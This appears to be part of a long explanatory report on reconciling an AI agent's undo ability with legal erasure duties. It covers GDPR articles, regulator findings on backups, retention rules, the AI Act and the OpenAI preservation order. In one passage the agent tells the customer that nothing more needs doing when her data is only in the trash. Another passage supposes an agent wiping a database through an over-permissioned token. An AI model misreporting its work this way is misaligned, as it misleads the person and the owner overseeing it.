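In another respect, the definition appears narrower than the law. Suppose the customer's neighbour wrote to the company and mentioned the customer's new kitchen. That email would exist in both worlds, so the company could keep it and still meet the definition, although the GDPR's right to erasure covers personal data concerning the customer, whoever supplied it. Garg and colleagues also assume that the organisation is honest and has already accepted the request. They offer no way for the customer to check that the data is gone, since a dishonest company could always keep a secret copy.

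Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) consider the definition too strict about what outsiders learn. In *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, they point out that no public bulletin board could meet it, because other people have read the posts. Under their alternative, deletion-as-control, an organisation may use a person's data freely until that person asks for deletion. After that, the organisation's dealings with everyone else must be enough to explain what remains in its memory. If Bob copied Alice's post and published it himself, the board may keep Bob's copy.

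*Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) also separates deletion from secrecy. The dispute matters little for the customer's emails and contract, which the company never published. It would matter if the company had put the photographs of her kitchen on its website.

Garg and colleagues do allow for organisations that store data with someone else. Under a conditional version of the definition, a company passes if its own conduct would leave no trace as long as its suppliers delete what it tells them to. The kitchen company needs this version because its suppliers hold all the records.

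### Why both cannot hold at once

Undo requires a way to restore the state before the agent acted, when the customer's records still existed, but erasure requires leaving things effectively as if those records had never existed.

If the company can still undo the deletion of her contract today, then by the two conditions for undo, a full copy exists and the company can reach it. A test that reads this copy distinguishes the real world from the ideal one, so the company has not erased the contract. If the company has erased it, no copy remains to restore. The company therefore cannot meet both demands for the same data at the same time.

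Encryption doesn't avoid the contradiction, because the company can undo the deletion only until it destroys the key, and until then it has not erased the contract.

Every genuine erasure therefore belongs in class R4. Under Waghmare and Sufi's default policy, an agent could hide the customer's records without asking, but it could never erase them alone. Saving a copy first would lower the deletion to class R1, but only because the records would still exist in the copy.

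Undo and erasure contradict each other only when both must hold at the same moment. Garg and colleagues compare the two worlds after the deletion procedure has finished, and their definition sets no limit on how long the procedure may take, so a company can keep a deletion reversible at first and complete the erasure later. Some existing systems work this way. Chakraborty and colleagues sort nine deletion mechanisms by whether anyone can recover the data, listing seven as irreversible and two, DELF and Edna, as having a reversible window.

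*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found almost no work on undoing the consequences of a corrupted memory. It also found no formal description of how deleting an entry should spread to the summaries, indexes and later actions that depend on it.

### When the last copy disappears

A company can allow undo first and erase afterward only if the last copy is gone before the erasure deadline. Suppose the company hides a record at time *h*, the undo window lasts *w*, and each backup is kept for *b*.

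If the backups include the trash, a backup made just before the purge still contains the record. The purge happens at *h* + *w*, and that backup expires a further *b* later:

last copy gone = *h* + *w* + *b*

If the backups leave out the trash, the newest one that contains the record dates from just before the company hid it, and it expires at *h* + *b*. The copy in the trash disappears at *h* + *w*. Whichever happens later decides:

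last copy gone = *h* + max(*w*, *b*)

Undo and erasure are compatible if both the undo window and the backups expire before the erasure deadline, normally about a month after a request like the customer's. An unlimited undo window always misses that deadline, however soon the backups expire. So does a backup kept indefinitely, such as a copy on an external drive that nobody wipes.

The cloud database company Snowflake builds both periods into its product. Customers can restore changed or deleted data for one day as standard, or for up to 90 days in the more expensive edition, according to Snowflake. Snowflake then keeps the data for another seven days, which customers can't shorten, according to its *Understanding and viewing Fail-safe*. The last copy therefore disappears after eight days at the standard setting and 97 at the longest, although a long-running query on old data can extend these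 totals by delaying the start of the seven days. BigQuery, Google's equivalent, has an undo window of two to seven days and a separate fail-safe period, according to Google Cloud's *Data retention with time travel and fail-safe*.

During Snowflake's final seven days, the customer's data has not been erased, but the customer can restore it only by opening a case with Snowflake's support staff, who may need several days and don't guarantee success. Waghmare and Sufi would call such a recovery hard, since it depends on someone else. The seven days are useful after a disaster, but they do little for an owner whose agent deleted the wrong folder.

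For the kitchen company, we assume that each nightly backup lasts 14 days and that the agent hid everything on the day of the request. The undo windows are the defaults. The other figures are the number of days until the last copy is gone, excluding the suppliers' internal backups.

| Data | Undo window | If backups include the trash | If backups leave out the trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 7 | 21 | 14 |
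| Mail | 55 | 69 | 55 |
| Contacts | 90 | 104 | 90 |

Only the files would be gone within a month. The figure for mail includes both the user's 30 days and the administrator's 25. An owner who counted only the user's 30 days, and whose backups left out the trash, would wrongly conclude that the mail just meets the deadline. For erasure, *w* has to run until nobody in the company can restore the data, even though the agent lost that ability weeks earlier.

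The formula also gives the longest undo window the company can offer. With 31 days until the deadline and backups that include the trash and are kept for 14 days, the window can last at most 17 days. If the company first spends ten days confirming who the customer is, only seven remain. If it keeps backups for more than 31 days, it would miss the deadline even without an undo window, because the backup from the night before the request would still exist when the deadline passed.

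All this assumes that every purge runs on schedule and that the trash and the backups hold the only copies.

### Erased records that come back

The calculation also assumes that nobody uses the backups. Suppose the customer's folder was purged from the trash on 8 March, as planned. On 10 March the owner discovers that the agent damaged other customers' files on 1 March, and restores the whole file store from the backup of 28 February. This repairs the damaged files but also brings back the customer's folder. The restored folder isn't in the trash, so no purge will remove it, and it will stay until someone notices.

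Waghmare and Sufi found this same fault in their file and database tests. Restoring a whole snapshot reverses every later change, including a colleague's new paragraph or a lawful erasure. A merge that keeps later edits should also keep later deletions, although they didn't test that case. Even then, the saved version that the merge relies on would contain the erased text.

Snowflake warns customers that restoring data to a point before a batch of deletions brings the deleted personal data back, and that they will have to delete it again. It says they can reverse a mistaken deletion more narrowly by restoring only the records of the person concerned. Restoring only the files the agent had damaged would have spared the kitchen company this problem, provided the owner knew which ones they were.

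Agents may make such restorations more common. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns both an agent's working context and its environment to an earlier checkpoint when a long task goes wrong. If the agent had erased data between the checkpoint and the failure, rewinding the files would restore that data unless something outside the checkpoint had recorded the erasure.

Many organisations had no specific procedure for applying erasure requests to backups, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) report *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure, and half of those that responded raised concerns about backups. The law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB report on the right to erasure* adds that some organisations have no process to stop deleted data from returning when they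 restore a backup.

Ordinary users have also seen deleted data return. In May 2024, some iPhone owners who installed iOS 17.5 found that photos they had deleted, in some cases years earlier, were back in their libraries, though nobody had deliberately restored an old snapshot. Apple called the problem rare and blamed a corrupted database, according to heise online's *iPhone photos deleted years ago return*. The files had stayed on the devices and moved to newer ones through backups and transfers, AppleInsider's *iOS resurrected photo bug fixed with iOS 17.5.1 detailed by Apple* reports.

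Where an organisation can't safely edit its backups, the EDPB expects it to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to restored systems. Such an erasure list is hard to reconcile with the strict definition of erasure, because each entry is itself a trace of the customer. If she had never written, the company would have no entry about her. Garg and colleagues sketch a looser variant in which an organisation may remember that it deleted something, but not what the data was. An erasure list needs slightly more information than that, because the company has to recognise the customer's records when it restores an old backup.

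## What must be erased, and whether trash and backups count

The kitchen company has to satisfy the GDPR, not Garg and colleagues' definition of erasure. The GDPR uses the word throughout but never defines it, so the company must work out its duties from several of the regulation's articles and from what regulators have written about them.

### Duties that apply without a request

Article 5 of the GDPR allows an organisation to hold only the personal data that its stated purpose needs, a principle called data minimisation. Under the storage limitation principle, the organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people for no longer than the purpose requires. Wiggin's *Retention Principle* (2022), a talk from a British law firm, describes this as simple in theory and much harder in practice.

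Neither duty depends on a complaint. Suppose a man asked the kitchen company for a quote in 2022 and then bought elsewhere. The agent filed his name, his address and a floor plan of his house. The company had a reason to keep these while he might still place an order, perhaps for a few months. Four years later it no longer has a reason, but the never-delete rule has stopped the agent from removing the file and the owner has forgotten about it. The company is breaching storage limitation, even though the man has never complained.

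In a similar case, the EDPB reports, Malta's data protection authority ordered a vehicle insurer to erase the data of someone who had asked for a quotation but never taken out a policy, because no law required the insurer to keep it. Finland's authority fined a parking enforcement company €75,000, partly for failing to delete data it no longer needed, and a court later reduced the fine to €70,000.

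Article 17 gives people the right to ask for erasure, but it also places a duty directly on the controller. The controller "shall be obliged to erase personal data without undue delay" when one of the article's grounds applies, in the wording given on *Right of deletion*, a page from Spain's tax agency. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in March 2024 that this duty does not depend on a request, holding in a case about Újpest, a district of Budapest, that a data protection authority may order erasure even if the people concerned have not asked for it.

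Few people ask organisations to erase their data. Most of the organisations that answered the EDPB's survey on erasure had received no requests in the previous two years, so they would have deleted no data in that time if they had deleted it only on request.

Under the GDPR, the controller has to set its own retention period for each purpose, and the EDPB found that small organisations in particular struggled with this. One took the longest period for any of its activities and applied it to all of them. A never-delete rule with no purge behind it goes further and applies an unlimited period to everything. Some organisations do better with what the EDPB calls a data deletion matrix, a table that lists the legal basis and retention period for each type of data. An agent could follow such a table without judging for itself whether anyone still needs a given file, but somebody has to keep the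 table up to date. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects organisations to review their data regularly and to erase or anonymise what they no longer need.

Article 5 also contains a security principle, reproduced in the ICO's *A guide to the data protection principles* (2023), that favors the never-delete rule. It requires a controller to protect personal data against accidental loss and destruction. A company whose agent wipes the customer database by mistake may therefore have broken the same article as a company that keeps old quotes forever. A never-delete rule is a sensible security measure as long as something other than the agent handles storage limitation.

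Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, requires the controller to build these principles into its systems when it chooses them and while it runs them. By default, a system should process only the personal data that each purpose needs, and the article expressly applies this to the storage period. The kitchen company's owner made this kind of design choice when setting up the agent. A never-delete rule combined with an automatic purge after 30 days is probably compatible with Article 25. The same rule is hard to defend if nothing else deletes data, because the company would keep data too long even if everyone followed their instructions.

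### Grounds and exceptions

A person can demand erasure under Article 17 on any of six grounds:

1. The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected or used it for.
2. The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis for using the data.
3. The person successfully objects to the processing, or objects to direct marketing.
4. The controller has processed the data unlawfully.
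5. EU or national law requires the controller to erase the data.
6. An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has added a seventh ground for erasure. It covers data that an organisation processed because of certain unfounded malicious allegations. *Extension to right to erasure*, a post on the legal blog Information Rights and Wrongs, reports that regulations made on 31 March 2026 brought the new ground into effect.

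Article 17 also lists five exceptions. The right does not apply to the extent that the controller needs the data:

- for free expression or the public's access to information;
- because EU or national law obliges it to process the data, or for a task it performs in the public interest or under official authority;
- for reasons of public interest in public health;
- for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it;
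- to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

A single letter can involve several of these. The kitchen customer's emails about delivery dates fall under the first ground once the company has finished the job and no longer needs them. If she consented to the company photographing her kitchen for its brochure, her letter withdraws that consent. If the company sends her a newsletter, the letter is also an objection to direct marketing, which the company's own interests can't override. The two invoices probably fall under the exception for legal obligations, so the company may keep them for as long as the tax rules require.

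An exception covers only the data that the controller needs for that reason. More than a dozen authorities told the EDPB about difficulties with this. Some organisations applied an exception automatically, without looking at the individual case. Some also did nothing to protect the data they were entitled to keep. The EDPB recommends separating such data from the rest or restricting its use, so the invoices should not remain in a general folder that the agent reads every time it drafts an email.

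Organisations rejected either hardly any erasure requests or more than half of them. The authorities that carried out formal enforcement found most refusals justified. A hospital or a tax office will often have a legal reason to keep what people want erased.

### The time limit

Under Article 12, the controller must tell the person, without undue delay and within one month at the latest, what it has done about a request. The month starts when the organisation receives the request, even if nobody there recognises it. ICO's *Right to erasure* explains that a person may make the request verbally or in writing, to any part of the organisation, and need not use the words "request for erasure" or mention the law. An email that says "please get rid of everything you have on me" at the bottom of a complaint about a cupboard door counts as a request. If the agent reads the company's mail, the month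 starts when that email reaches the agent's inbox.

The ICO counts from the day of receipt to the same date in the next month, so a request received on 1 March needs an answer by 1 April. February is shorter, so the ICO suggests that organisations wanting a fixed number use 28 days. Using 28 days instead of 31 takes three days off the kitchen company's undo window. If its backups include the trash and last 14 days, the longest safe window is 14 days rather than 17.

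The company can extend the limit by two months if the request is complex or the person has made several requests, but it must tell her within the first month and explain why. A supplier's 90-day recycle bin is unlikely to make the request complex, since the company could have changed the setting or used the permanent command. Even a valid extension would end on 1 June, 92 days after the request. That is too short for the default settings if the backups include the recycle bin, because the contact record would then survive for 104 days.

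Identity checks are a little easier to fit in, because ICO's guidance says an organisation with real doubts about who is writing need not comply until it receives the extra information it asked for. Waiting ten days for the customer's proof would therefore not shorten the undo window, but it would shrink if her letter sat unopened for ten days.

If the company refuses all or part of the request, it has the same month to give its reasons and tell her she can complain to the regulator or go to court. The company can also refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The ICO's examples include a request that the person offers to withdraw in return for a benefit.

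Article 12 sets a one-month limit for answering the request, but Article 17 requires the erasure itself "without undue delay" and sets no fixed period. A company that could have erased the photographs on 2 March but does it on 31 March may be late, even though it is still within the month. It is less clear whether a company that has answered honestly may take longer than the month to remove some copies, such as those in backups. The undo windows were calculated with the month as the deadline for every copy, which is the cautious reading.

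### People who received a copy

The kitchen company gave the customer's address to a delivery firm and her measurements to a worktop supplier. Article 19 requires the company to tell each recipient that it has erased the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also tell the customer who the recipients are if she asks. The ICO counts processors as recipients, so they include the firms that host the company's mail and files.

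If the company had published the photographs of her kitchen on its website, Article 17 would also require it to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers using them that she wants links and copies erased. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*.

These notices are a problem for an agent that is supposed to make only reversible changes. If it picked the wrong customer, it can take the folder out of the trash, but it can't take back an email to the worktop supplier, which may already have deleted measurements it needed. It would be sensible to send the notices only after someone has checked that the right records are in the trash. But waiting for months would defeat their purpose, because the recipients would keep using the data.

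### The Digital Omnibus has not changed these duties

The GDPR amendments in the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, are not yet law. A June 2026 draft of the member states' position would have amended fourteen of the regulation's articles, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). White reports that the member states settled their position in October, but that negotiations on a final text can't begin until the Parliament agrees on its own position.

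*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the groups in the Parliament were still far apart in early October. *Digitaler Omnibus*, a running collection of articles on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the changes as a proposal on 17 November. NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the existing rules apply in full and regulators keep all their powers until the institutions agree. The kitchen company should therefore follow the current text and check again before it relies on any of the details.

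### Hidden rows and trash folders

If the supplier of the customer database handles a deletion by marking the row so that no screen shows it, the company still stores the row, and Article 4 of the GDPR counts storage as processing. The EDPB found organisations that let people delete an account, a profile or an app, kept the data in their internal systems, and mistakenly believed they had complied with a request for erasure. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about exam scripts, the Court of Justice took erasure to mean destroying the scripts.

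In PostgreSQL, for example, even a row that has really been deleted may stay on the disk until routine maintenance clears it. The EDPB doesn't discuss such remnants. A company that runs the maintenance on schedule can probably say that it erased the row without undue delay. It would have a weaker case if it had switched the maintenance off or kept a tool for reading deleted rows.

Data in a trash folder has not been erased, because the owner can open the folder and put everything back. This is true even if the company tells the customer that her emails are "deleted", the word the mail program uses.

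Moving data to the trash can still help a controller comply with Article 18, which gives people a right to have processing restricted in some situations. The controller then keeps the data but largely stops using it. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, suggest ways to do this, such as moving data temporarily to another system or making it unavailable to users, and soft deletion does much the same. The EDPB recommends considering restriction when a controller needs time to determine whether it has to grant a request.

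The agent's first step on 1 March was reasonable because it took the records out of use while a person could still decide about the invoices. Its mistake was to report that nothing more needed to be done. For the trash to work as a restriction, the agent should also stop reading it. If it searches the trash for background when writing to another customer, it is still using the data.

### Masked and anonymised records

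Companies often want to keep part of a record. The kitchen company may want to know how many white kitchens it sold in March, and deleting whole rows would make that count wrong. Replacing the customer's name seems to solve the problem, and an agent under a never-delete rule may also favor it because editing a field isn't literally a deletion.

If the agent changes her name to "Customer 4471" but leaves her address, the record is still about her. The same is true if it replaces her name with a code and keeps a list that links codes to names, which data protection lawyers call pseudonymisation. Several authorities found that some organisations had only pseudonymised or partly masked records in response to erasure requests. The EDPB considers that this does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion.

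Anonymisation counts as erasure if it works. The GDPR doesn't apply to information that no longer relates to an identifiable person, and its storage limitation principle refers only to data in a form that permits identification. The EDPB found that organisations commonly anonymise data instead of deleting it, often to keep statistics, with varying success. An organisation's size didn't predict the result, since some medium-sized ones used strong methods and some large ones relied on weak masking.

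Many of them were unsure what counts as anonymous, legally or technically. The EDPB is preparing guidelines that take account of the Court of Justice's September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. Until it publishes them, the company has to ask whether anyone could still identify the customer by means they are reasonably likely to use. Removing her name and address from the contact record may be enough to anonymize a table of kitchen colors, but it is not enough for a photograph that shows a family portrait on the wall, or a note that mentions the only house in the village with a thatched roof. Free text is the hardest part, because an agent can reliably empty a field called "name" but may miss the signature at the foot of an email.

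Anonymisation raises the same conflict between undo and erasure as deletion does. If the agent saves a copy of the original record before it removes the name, the company can match the two and identify the customer again, so the edited record isn't anonymous while the copy exists. Without a copy, the change is as final as a deletion, so a never-delete rule that ignores such edits would still let the agent destroy data.

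### What the authorities found about backups

The EDPB published its findings on erasure in February 2026. Thirty-two authorities had contacted 7,943 controllers in 2025, and 764 answered a common questionnaire. Of those, 431 were in the public sector, 325 were in the private sector, and eight fitted neither category. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average.

Half of the authorities had concerns about backups, including missing procedures. Many controllers excluded backups from erasure requests by default without giving a reason. One controller also assumed that personal data in emails was out of scope. For the kitchen company, that assumption would exempt about sixty messages, most of what it holds about the customer.

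Organisations that did remove data from backups used very different methods. Some waited for a new backup to overwrite the old one, for example every month. Others relied on fixed retention periods for backups, which varied widely even within one organisation. Some deleted everything by hand. A few replaced the personal data in the backup with strings of random characters, which the EDPB lists as a good practice because it leaves the backup's structure intact. Controllers reported particular trouble with older systems and large cloud services, and some said they had to preserve a backup as a whole.

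The survey is better evidence of what kinds of problems exist than of how common they are. "Half" refers to authorities that raised a concern, whether they had seen a handful of organisations or more than a hundred. The answers probably also make organisations look better prepared than they are. Four of the authorities that contacted the most organisations heard back from 0.6% to 14% of them, and the suggested reasons include having no procedure to describe and fear of an investigation. More than half of the private companies that answered were large, and only about a quarter were small or very small. The EDPB thinks small organisations that get few or no requests are unlikely to have any procedure, so a kitchen installer with one agent and an external drive is probably worse prepared than the typical respondent.

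The EDPB accepts that a controller may sometimes leave a backup unaltered, because backups protect personal data against incidents such as ransomware and editing them can make them less reliable. The organisation then needs to keep a list of erasures and apply them, as far as possible, after restoring a backup. The EDPB is discussing restoration after a data breach, but the same reasoning applies equally when an owner restores a backup to repair an agent's mistake.

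The EDPB has not settled how long the untouched backup may last. One authority looked at an organisation that deleted backup data in increments over long periods, and found it difficult to conclude that this was erasure "without undue delay". The EDPB says it may issue guidance on what those words mean for backups. The kitchen company can probably defend backups that expire after 14 days if it has a clear schedule and an erasure list, but it can't use the same defense for a drive in a drawer with no expiry date.

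### British, French and Danish guidance

The UK regulator, the ICO, has the most developed answer. It requires an organisation that receives a valid erasure request to take steps to erase the data from backups as well as live systems, but accepts that a backup copy may stay until the organisation overwrites it on an established schedule. Meanwhile, the organisation must put the data "beyond use", which means holding the backup only until it is replaced and not using its data for any other purpose. The ICO considers such a copy unlikely to pose a significant risk, though this depends on the context. The organisation must also be "absolutely clear" with the person about what will happen to the backup.

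ICO introduced the idea of putting data "beyond use" in 2012, under an earlier law, for organisations that could not easily delete it. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reported at the time that ICO would generally treat putting data beyond use as compliant, even if the organisation had not deleted it. Technology Law Dispatch's *The UK Information Commissioner's Office issues new guidance* (2012) lists four safeguards. The organisation must not intend to use or access the data, must give no other organisation access to it, must protect it with appropriate security, and must commit to deleting it permanently when that is technically feasible.

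The kitchen company's trash folder would fail this test because the agent and the owner can both open it, and emptying it is already feasible. The nightly backup might pass, but only if the agent can't read it. If the owner lets the agent restore single files from the backup whenever something looks wrong, the backup is in use, and so is the customer's contract stored in it.

The ICO's guidance doesn't bind companies in the EU, and its wording may change. Another ICO page, *The right to erasure and the right to restriction*, is marked as under review following the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025.

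France's regulator, CNIL, took a similar position in an answer that the storage company Quantum published in 2018. According to Quantum, CNIL said a company need not take a backup apart to remove one person's data. The company must tell the person clearly that their data has been deleted from the live systems, that a copy may remain in a backup, and when that copy will expire. It may use the backup only to restore its systems, and it must delete the person's data again after a restoration. This is a supplier's report of a regulator's answer, so it carries less weight than published guidance.

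The Danish regulator, Datatilsynet, is stricter and expects controllers to delete personal data from backups too, if that is technically possible. If it isn't, they may leave the data there but must delete it again if they restore the backup.

The three regulators would probably all accept the kitchen company's 14-day backups if its supplier offers no way to edit them. They might disagree about a company whose backups encrypt each customer's data under a separate key, because destroying one key would make that customer's data unreadable in every backup without affecting anyone else's. Under the Danish approach, the company would find it hard to argue that deletion was technically impossible, whereas the ICO's approach would still give it some room to wait for the normal schedule.

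This suggests that the agent could have sent a better reply on 1 March, telling the customer that the company had taken her data out of use, that it would remove everything except two invoices from its live systems by a stated date, and that copies in the nightly backups would expire 14 days after that. The reply would have been true only if the owner had first shortened the 90-day window for contacts or agreed to use the permanent command.

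### California's Delete Act

California's 2023 Delete Act lets residents send a single deletion request to every registered data broker through a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). Data brokers are businesses that sell personal information about people they have no direct relationship with. Under the GDPR, by contrast, someone who wants data erased has to find and write to each controller, which is hardly possible with companies they have never heard of.

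The platform opened to residents on 1 January 2026, and the brokers' duties began on 1 August. Each broker must collect new requests at least once every 45 days and has another 45 days to process them, so a deletion can take up to about 90 days. A broker that fails to delete faces a penalty of $200 per request per day. Independent audits begin in 2028. Until then, the state relies mainly on the brokers' own records and on enforcement by its privacy agency.

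The fixed cycle makes it clear when brokers must delete, which "without undue delay" doesn't. The request also stays in force, so a broker must delete any new information it acquires about the person at least every 45 days, unless an exception applies. The British right is narrower, since the ICO's guidance limits it to the data an organisation holds when it receives the request. To honor a standing request, a broker has to keep a record of whom to delete, so California's system in effect requires an erasure list.

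California is more lenient about backups. Regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, let a business postpone deletion from an archived or backup system until it restores that system to active use, or next accesses it or uses it for a sale, disclosure or commercial purpose. The regulations set no deadline for erasing an untouched backup, so a deletion request alone would not force a business to wipe one. But the Act separately forbids businesses to keep personal information for longer than is reasonably necessary.

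## Legal duties to keep data

Other rules require the kitchen company to keep data, and they are the best legal argument for a never-delete rule. Some of these rules are in the GDPR itself.

### Accidental deletion as a data breach

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach, in Article 4(12), covers not only leaks but also breaches of security that lead to the accidental or unlawful destruction or loss of personal data. An agent that wipes the customer database because the owner gave it a token with too many permissions has probably caused a breach, even if no outsider saw any records.

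Under Article 33, the company then has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected. Losing a list of delivery dates is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a clinic that loses its patients' allergy records may put them in danger. Article 33 also requires the company to keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

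Article 32 also requires controllers, as a security measure where the risk makes it appropriate, to be able to restore access to personal data promptly after a physical or technical incident. A company with no backups and an agent that can permanently delete anything would struggle to show that it has this ability. The same law requires both recoverability and erasure, and a never-delete rule is an easy way to help with recoverability.

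Soft deletion can also spare a company from having to decide whether to report a data loss. If the agent moves the wrong folder to the trash and the owner restores it the same afternoon, there is probably nothing to report. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday and had it back by Monday. If the GDPR had applied, Crane would have spent most of the 72 hours allowed for reporting deciding whether to report a loss he believed was permanent.

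These articles don't protect data from every deletion, because the definition of a breach covers only accidental or unlawful destruction. If the agent erases the customer's photographs at her request and also deletes another customer's folder by mistake, only the second deletion is a breach. Article 32 is a good reason to keep a restorable copy until somebody has checked which folders the agent deleted, but not to keep her photographs after that. It sets no retention period for backups, and its requirement for prompt restoration concerns how fast a company can recover data, not how far back its backups must go.

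### Tax records and other fixed periods

Tax law is more specific. The EU's VAT Directive lets each member state decide how long businesses must store invoices. Germany cut its period from ten years to eight at the start of 2025. The period starts at the end of the calendar year in which the business issued the invoice. If the kitchen company is German and issued both invoices in June 2025, it must keep them until 31 December 2033, even if the customer asks it to erase them. The period can run longer if the tax office can still reassess that year's taxes.

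German law also requires businesses to keep commercial letters for six years, and an email counts if it concerns a transaction. Of the customer's sixty emails, the rule probably covers those in which the customer and the business agreed the price or changed the order, but not one about where the fitters would park. An agent that permanently deleted all sixty on 1 March might have broken the law, and an agent told to sort them could easily put some in the wrong group. That risk is a good reason to let a person check the sorting before any deletion becomes final, but it doesn't justify keeping emails the rule doesn't cover, such as the one about parking, until 2031.

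Some rules on keeping data also require its deletion. The EU's anti-money-laundering directive of 2015 requires banks and certain other businesses to keep customers' identity documents and transaction records for five years after the relationship ends. They must then delete the personal data unless national law provides otherwise, and a member state can extend the period by at most five more years. A bank whose systems never deleted anything would eventually break the deletion requirement.

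### Logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its most detailed requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

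The log duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to certain regulated products, such as medical devices. This amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It is separate from the GDPR amendments that the EU institutions are still negotiating.

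The duties do not apply to a system already on the market or in use before those dates unless its design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The kitchen company's agent answers mail and files documents, so it is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. It would become high-risk if the owner also let it rank applicants for a fitter's job. Once the rules applied, the company would have to keep the agent's logs for at least six months, and a rejected applicant could not simply have them erased before then. But six months is a minimum, and the GDPR's storage limitation principle still applies to any personal data in the logs, so the company could not rely on the AI Act to justify keeping every log forever.

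The amendment also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for some AI systems, order the operator of a system it supervises to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. The provision sets no retention period, but an order can cover only what is necessary for the check. An operator that ignores an order can be fined.

### Legal holds

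A legal hold is a duty to preserve data that may be needed in a court case or investigation. In US federal courts, the duty generally begins when an organisation can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. The organisation must then suspend any routine deletion that would destroy relevant material, and a judge can penalise it for losing data it should have kept.

A never-delete rule for an agent is not enough to comply with a hold. Suppose the kitchen customer says that a badly fitted sink flooded her kitchen, and her emails about it are in the trash. The rule forbids the agent to delete them permanently, but it doesn't bind the mail system, which will purge them after 30 days. Somebody has to move the emails out of the trash or place a hold on the mailbox.

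The never-delete rule is also much broader than a legal hold. The dispute about the sink gives the company a reason to keep this customer's emails and the photographs of her kitchen, but not the floor plan of the man who asked for a quote in 2022.

### The OpenAI preservation order

In 2025 a court in New York ordered OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT conversations, including those that users had deleted themselves. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied the newspaper's articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduced those articles for users. Other news publishers brought similar cases. Stored conversations, which the court calls output logs, could show how often ChatGPT reproduced the articles.

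When a user deleted a chat or closed a temporary one, OpenAI normally removed the conversation from its systems within 30 days. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop these deletions. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. She gave the example of someone who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence.

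The publishers renewed their request in May, and on the 13th Wang (2025), in *Order*, directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until the court decided otherwise. This applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The two-page order doesn't analyse any particular privacy law.

In a letter dated the next day, OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider. It argued that it already held tens of billions of conversations, far more than any expert could review, and that the publishers had not shown that the deleted ones were any different. It also objected that it could no longer honor a user's decision to delete a chat about a relative's illness or immigration status. Wang refused in a second *Order* (2025) on 16 May because nobody had established that the deleted chats resembled the retained ones, as OpenAI assumed.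 She left open whether the burden was proportionate and put the question on the agenda for a hearing on 27 May.

On 3 June, OpenAI (2025) took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing that full compliance would take months of engineering work and that the publishers had no evidence of real users reading their articles through ChatGPT. Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He also suggested that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings, as *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports.

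The judges' reasoning resembles the argument for never-delete rules. Nobody knew whether the deleted chats contained unusual evidence, and a later ruling could not bring back chats that had been erased, whereas OpenAI could always delete preserved chats after the case. But ChatGPT users, who were not parties to the lawsuit, bore most of the privacy harm from waiting. Anyone who counts this harm as almost zero will nearly always favor preservation.

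The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business use through OpenAI's API, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It didn't affect the Enterprise and Edu versions. Some API customers had an agreement under which OpenAI stored neither their prompts nor its answers, so there was nothing to preserve. OpenAI says it kept the preserved data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

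### What stayed preserved after September 2025

The continuing duty lasted about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the parties agreed to on 9 October, ended it with effect from 26 September. OpenAI could resume its normal deletion of new data. It still had to keep data it had already set aside under the preservation order, except for conversations that originated in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

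A user in Chicago who deleted a chat in June 2025 therefore can't assume it is gone, but the order no longer requires OpenAI to keep a chat that a user in Lyon deleted the same day.

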